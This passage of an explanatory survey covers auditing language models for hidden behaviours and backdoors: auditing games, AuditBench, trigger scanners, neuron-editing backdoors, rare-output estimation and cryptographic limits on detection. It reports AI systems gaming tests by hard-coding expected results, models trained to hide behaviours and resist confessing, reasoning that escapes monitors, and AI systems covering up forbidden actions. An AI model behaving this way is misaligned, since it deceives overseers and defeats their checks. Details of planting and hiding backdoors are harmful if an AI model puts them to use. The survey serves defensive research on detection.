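The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three of the four teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without the training data. The successful teams all found the small part of the data that described reward models' errors, which let them read the full list or ask the model for it.

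The teams chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own personality, and wrote the start of its answers for it to continue. One researcher on the best team got the fastest result, in 90 minutes, using sparse autoencoders. The team gave the model sentences about AI systems with concerning behaviours, looked at which features were active, and found one that was most active on training documents about reward models' errors.

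Anthropic found the same documents by using the same sentence in an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning, so this result can be explained without assuming that the activations revealed the model's secret. The autoencoder did have an advantage in another test, where the model put chocolate into an omelette. A search for similar text returned only recipes, while the features active at that moment included some about reward models' errors. Switching those features on and off changed whether the model added the chocolate.

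The omelette example is better evidence for interpretability, because the features linked an odd behaviour to a cause that the text did not mention. But the game as a whole mostly shows the value of having the data. Four teams and one model are too few to rank the tools, and Anthropic warns that there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a real model.

### AuditBench and automated auditors

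People who have taken part in such a game can't play it again, since they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces them with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit with different tools. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version praises everything written by Anthropic researchers and treats other people normally. Another slightly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

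The researchers trained half the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is more generous than a real audit would be.

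| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the suspect model | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose beginnings the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. In each, a second model wrote a wide range of prompts and the agent read the results. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never tried it.

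The tools that look inside the model helped only on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

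Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in only one case, a model that argues against AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see the model's active features. Several of these features were about governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Supplying the start of the model's answers worked better, revealing the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

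The agent often failed even when it had useful evidence. For a model that cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made results worse because the steered models produced false confessions, which the agent pursued. Newer agents may make better use of the same evidence, so the low scores partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent.

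The benchmark also leaves out much of what this kind of audit could use. The autoencoder and two other internal tools examined activations on 50 general prompts, which would not trigger many of the behaviours. None of the tools examined single neurons or compared a suspect model with the original Llama model. The results are therefore good evidence that feature lists add little to well-chosen prompts, but the benchmark did not test whether comparing neurons between the two models would help.

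### Scanning for triggers without a reference

AuditBench is about identifying what is wrong with a model, but a company that downloads many models may first want to know whether any of them contains a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner for this purpose in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It needs the model's weights but not an earlier version of the model, and it makes no assumption about what the trigger or the payload is.

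The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on three properties of backdoored models. The most useful is that these models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor. If the prompt contains only the markers that normally open a chat turn, the model may produce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects this text and looks for recurring strings.

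It then tests each string for signs that it is a trigger. The tokens of a real trigger attend mainly to each other, while the rest of the prompt pays them almost no attention. A trigger can also make the output far more predictable, which the scanner measures by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If a poem could begin with any of eight equally likely words, H is 3 bits. If the trigger gives one of them a probability of 99% and the others share the rest equally, H falls to about 0.1.

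The last property is that an inexact trigger can still activate a backdoor. Part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single token is enough, so the scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. If any one of the four tokens in Khilar's trigger worked alone, the auditor would have to try at most 49,152 tokens instead of every four-token phrase.

AI News (2026) reports results for 47 backdoored models, including versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. The scanner found 36 of the 41 (88%) that respond to the trigger with a fixed sentence. In most of the models that insert vulnerabilities into code, it reconstructed a trigger that worked. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

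Fixed sentences are easier to detect because they make both the memorised text and the fall in entropy stand out. Microsoft acknowledges that varying payloads are harder to reconstruct and that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation. Their own method could strengthen those signs, so an auditor might use both methods together.

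Memorisation does not help find a backdoor that the attacker planted without training. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons can plant a backdoor in a language model. Of all the threats in this field, this is the one where single neurons are most clearly the right unit of analysis. Such a backdoor is also hard to find by reading the passages that activate each neuron most, because little ordinary text activates the edited neurons.

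The edits leave a recognisable structure in the weights. AI agents built a detector that, without access to the original models, flagged 91.4% of the edited models in a test set and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. That false alarm rate would be a problem when scanning a large collection of models. If 100 of 10,000 models had such a backdoor, the detector would correctly flag about 91 and wrongly flag about 960, so only one alarm in eleven or twelve would be real. An auditor who had the original weights could subtract them from the edited ones and see the few neurons that differ, provided nobody had since fine-tuned the rest of the model.

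### Steering as a substitute for detection

Someone who suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger might try to disable the backdoor by adding a fixed direction to the model's activations. Harabor and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They derived the direction from six questions that Anthropic researchers had earlier used to build a probe (a simple classifier on activations) that detects when a backdoored model is about to misbehave.

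The direction worked no better than random ones. No single setting disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would not need this method to find it. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

The failure fits the language-switching models of Antoun and colleagues, in which the features that detected the trigger rarely controlled the behaviour. A probe's direction could likewise detect very well while giving little control over the behaviour. Some other features in those models could make the model change language without the trigger. An auditor could use such features to see a payload before knowing its trigger.

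### Whether the test models are too easy

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose, and those alterations may be easier to find than real ones. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results, and think the differences they found are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking regardless of the text.

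They tested this by replacing the component of the new model's activations along δ with the old model's component. The new model became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In two of the three models tested, it also became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift were overfitting. The shift is so strong that GPT-5 could still identify the aim of the fine-tuning when the new model was compared with the version from before chat training. That comparison also included all the changes from chat training, which left little or no trace on its own.

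Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data mostly removes the shift. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 documents already made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no auditing agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. The models, particularly the Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces. Still, a developer's normal training mixes many subjects and aims, and a hidden behaviour that arose in it would probably look more like the mixed case, so the 91% is best read as an upper limit for this method.

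The objection is weaker against some of the other results. *Diff Mining* found the relevant tokens in mixed data. In AuditBench, the models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger protection against confessing were hard to audit, and audits of them succeeded 22.2% of the time on average across tools. Most tools did worse on these models than chat alone, and none beat it by more than about two points. These models were also narrow fine-tunes, so narrow training does not by itself make a behaviour easy to find.

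Model organisms can also mislead because details of their training can affect results unpredictably. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate, using two Llama models, a well-known experiment in which a backdoor survived safety training. Whether the backdoor survived depended on the model, the optimiser used to insert it, and whether the training examples included written reasoning. Examples with reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less durable, although the original experiment had found the opposite. These details could also affect how visible a backdoor is in the weights, so a detector that has worked on backdoors inserted by one training method needs testing on others.

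## Cost, coverage and what cannot be ruled out

When researchers say that interpretability scales to large models, they may mean that they can describe every neuron, which is already affordable for many models. They may also mean that they can explain how the neurons work together, which is much harder, or that they can show that no dangerous behaviour remains. For some networks, cryptographers have good reason to think that no practical test can rule out a backdoor.

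### The cost of describing every neuron

At an assumed 5 cents per neuron, close to what Choi and colleagues paid for a similar model in 2024, a full set of descriptions for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would cost

36 × 12,288 × $0.05 = 442,368 × $0.05 ≈ $22,000

A person who spent one minute on each neuron would need about 7,400 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

Describing the neurons of the largest models would cost more, but not an absurd amount. Kimi reports that its open model K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A gated neuron has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream. If K3's residual stream had 7,000 dimensions and nearly all its parameters belonged to neurons, it would have about 130 million neurons, and describing them at the same price per neuron would cost about $7 million.

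This money can now pay for AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it, as those of Tigges and colleagues did. Automation also makes it practical to intervene on every neuron of a model. The *Neuron Persona Library* collected about 1.9 million replies from Qwen3-8B and used Claude Haiku 5.5 to label them.

Checking the results is harder to automate. No human has checked the library's labels, and all the replies answer a single question. Under strong interventions, about a third of the replies change if the computer processes them in different batches, although 536 of 580 clear cases held up when the library's makers reran them. If an auditor had a description for each end of every neuron's range, and even if only 1% were wrong, about 8,800 descriptions would be wrong without being marked as such.

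There is less evidence for the largest models. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but the sparsity figures Goodfire published in November 2026 all come from one 35-billion-parameter model. testingthewaters adds that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on the leading laboratories' models, whose architectures are not public.

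### Explaining how neurons combine

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. Describing single neurons is not enough to predict behaviour, because a neuron's effect depends on what other neurons are doing. Describing all of the about 98 billion pairs of neurons in Qwen3-8B would cost nearly $5 billion at 5 cents per pair, and a mechanism can involve far more than two neurons.

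Most pairs probably don't matter, but the ones that do depend on the input, so an auditor can't identify them in advance. inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons for each token, so the problem also grows with model size.

An investigator might not have to check every pair if the neurons in a mechanism represent related concepts, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts. However, Shone and Dunlap knew which facts they were tracing, a starting point that an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour lacks.

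### Triggers that are missing from the data

Suppose a trigger occurs in ordinary text once in 10¹² tokens, and the auditor searches a corpus of 10¹⁰ tokens, the size that Tigges and colleagues used. The expected number of occurrences is 10¹⁰ / 10¹² = 0.01, so the probability of finding at least one is

1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 1%

For a 95% chance that the corpus contains the trigger, the auditor would need about 3 × 10¹² tokens. Even then, the auditor would see the passage with the trigger only if it ranked among the neuron's strongest examples. An attacker can also choose a phrase that nobody writes, and then no corpus is large enough.

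Testing the model's behaviour on random inputs has the same difficulty. If a model passes n independent tests, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After ten billion clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about two failures a week for a service with a billion requests a day. This calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the tests, which is false if someone knows the trigger and uses it.

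Constructed inputs don't depend on how often a phrase occurs, but a search by optimisation needs some sign that it is getting closer. Take Khilar's four-token trigger, "Quartz ledger:", and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. If each correct token raised a neuron's activation by itself, a search could settle one position at a time and would need at most

4 × 49,152 ≈ 200,000

trials. If the neuron responded only to all four together, there would be nothing to guide the search through about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases. Microsoft's finding that part of a trigger often works suggests that many real backdoors are closer to the easy case, but an auditor can't count on it.

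An agent that writes its own test passages doesn't need this kind of guidance, but it would find no reason in a neuron's ordinary examples to try "Quartz ledger:".

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An auditor could also estimate how likely a bad output is without finding the trigger. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out to estimate

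Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D

where D is a precisely specified distribution of inputs, M(x) is the model's output, and C equals 1 if the output is of the unwanted kind.

Wu and Hilton studied a simple version in which the unwanted output is a single token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

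Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the output more common. It corrects for this by giving each input the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose the output occurs exactly when the last token is a certain word, which has probability 10⁻⁶ under p and 1/2 under q. About half the samples then produce the output, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the weighted average over all samples is about 10⁻⁶, the correct probability.

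Importance sampling can miss a narrow trigger because it still has to find inputs that produce the output, which activation extrapolation does not need to do. One version, which Wu and Hilton call Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the final activation vector from each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the output.

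For example, suppose the output requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is large for one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the true probability is 10⁻⁸. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have a large first part and 6.6 a large second part, but almost certainly none has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, about 43 of which would produce the output, so the estimate is 10⁻⁸. If the parts are not independent, the estimate can be far off.

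Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is promising because it might work where no search can. Their example is a model that converts its input into a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that code's probability.

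They hope such methods could eventually expose deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it believes it is in training. The auditor would specify a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. This is much harder than working with single tokens and four-layer models. The auditor would also need a strict definition of "catastrophic" to avoid false alarms from harmless accidents.

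Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no example and estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest outputs.

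Their own method estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It starts with many activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so eight stages that each keep one vector in ten give 10⁻⁸. A statistical model of typical activations keeps the copies realistic.

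The new method was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. If underestimating a risk is much worse than overestimating it, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. An auditor looking for a catastrophic behaviour might therefore prefer it, even though it is less accurate.

Both activation methods could badly underestimate the risk from a planted backdoor if its trigger moves activations in a direction that ordinary inputs hardly use. The methods extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs, which provide little information about that direction. Neither study tested its method on such a backdoor.

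### What cryptography says about undetectable backdoors

Better searches and estimates might not be enough even in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could include a backdoor so that anyone with a secret key can get an application approved by changing it very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector without the key,

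| P(alarm for a backdoored model) − P(alarm for an honest model) |

is negligibly small. For comparison, the difference was about 0.82 for the detector that flagged Zeng and colleagues' edited language models.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two settings, which differ in what the detector may see:

| | The detector can only query the model | The detector sees everything |
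|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | The model's answers to inputs of the detector's choice | The architecture, weights, training data and random numbers used in training |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers trained by particular methods that rely on random features |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices or random graphs have no efficient solution |

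A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding its shortest vectors appears to be extremely hard in many dimensions, though nobody has proved that it is. By the theorem, an efficient detector for the backdoor would also solve this problem. If someone found a fast way to solve it, the guarantee that no efficient detector exists would no longer hold.

Reading neurons is also a procedure applied to the weights, so if the assumption holds, no practical form of it can succeed on the networks in the right-hand column, however good the descriptions are. Nobody can therefore promise a general test that certifies models from untrusted sources as free of backdoors. Certificates of robustness have the same limit, because a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example can be indistinguishable from one that has no adversarial examples.

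These results don't show that ordinary backdoors are hidden. The result for detectors with full access covers two simple training methods, not the deep networks behind language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular methods. The result for any classifier applies only if the detector can't inspect the model's internals. Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the training process. If the attacker can only poison the data, they think existing defences would probably find traces.

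*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves part of this expectation for backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned examples, which include most of those studied in language models. The attacker's training run takes labelled examples and produces a model that recognises new triggers of the same kind, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the trigger condition by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use labelled examples to plant a condition that is too hard for any defender to learn from them.

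Kaneko tested whether a backdoor could work for the attacker yet be impossible for the defender to reconstruct, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trigger conditions that depended on a secret key. When the condition was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When it was designed to be as hard as a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. No setting produced such a backdoor.

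The theorem is more useful after an attack than before one. If the attacker used 500 labelled examples, a defender who has collected 500 from the same distribution can reconstruct the condition and block new triggers. An auditor who has never seen a trigger has none of these examples. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger condition from detecting that a backdoor exists. So the theorem rules out a cryptographic barrier for common backdoors but doesn't provide a way to find them.

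A client can also reduce the risk without detecting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company prove it ran the agreed training procedure correctly, with random numbers it could not choose. This is practical only if the client already knows which procedure to request. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger that depends on a slight change. But the client needs to know how large that change might be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. A little extra training is not a reliable fix, because some of these backdoors survive it.

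### How much assurance to expect

The most optimistic researchers expect to study whole networks much as scientists study nature, with AI agents running the experiments. Cammarata thinks this is possible because a network's neurons are mostly readable, so researchers don't have to untangle the network first. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might let researchers systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. People now discover jailbreaks only by trying them.

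*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) predicts that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will give something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe from a superintelligent system. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once thought it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The usual argument for that view is that a deceptive AI can easily fake its answers but not its internal processes. Nanda replies that this holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability tools, which also make errors and miss things.

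One of Nanda's reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers may understand most of a model and still miss the part that matters. Understanding 99.99% of Qwen3-8B's neurons would leave 44 unexplained, and Zeng and colleagues needed fewer than ten neurons to plant a backdoor in a language model. Nanda also cites superposition. That objection would be much weaker if Cammarata is right about neurons, but proving a negative would still be hard.

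A reader of Nanda's post suggested getting around it by running only the part of the model that researchers understand. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they cover. An explanation that closely reproduces the model's activations may also reproduce the hidden behaviour.

Nanda still sees interpretability as a useful layer of defence because it can catch problems that other methods miss. If behavioural tests missed 20% of dangerous models and an internal method missed 50%, and their errors were independent, only 10% would escape both. If each method missed half, it would take ten independent methods to get below 0.1%. In practice the errors won't be fully independent. For example, behavioural tests and neuron descriptions can both fail if the auditor's data doesn't contain the trigger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda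 also argued for a portfolio of methods and praised probes as simple but effective.

The disagreement with the optimists is partly about automation. Nanda feels unable to predict what large numbers of advanced AI researchers could achieve, and mentions that they might inspect every learned feature in detail. The agents that now describe neurons are an early step towards this. They reduce the effort needed to cover a network's parts, but no one has yet shown that they can find a mechanism that ordinary text never activates.

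Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards more immediate goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

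One of Lindsey's reasons is that current models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read the text may miss more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This trend also weakens a suggestion in Nanda's post that reading a model's written reasoning was an easier target than interpretability. Another of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

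These are reasons to hurry, but they don't imply that full decomposition is impossible. The new priorities also avoid part of the coverage problem. An incident investigation starts from an input that produced the behaviour, so nobody has to guess the trigger. A monitor checks the model's activations on every real request, including requests that contain a trigger no auditor has seen. But it can raise an alarm only if the payload, or the processing that leads to it, resembles something the monitor was trained to detect, and by then the model may already be acting.
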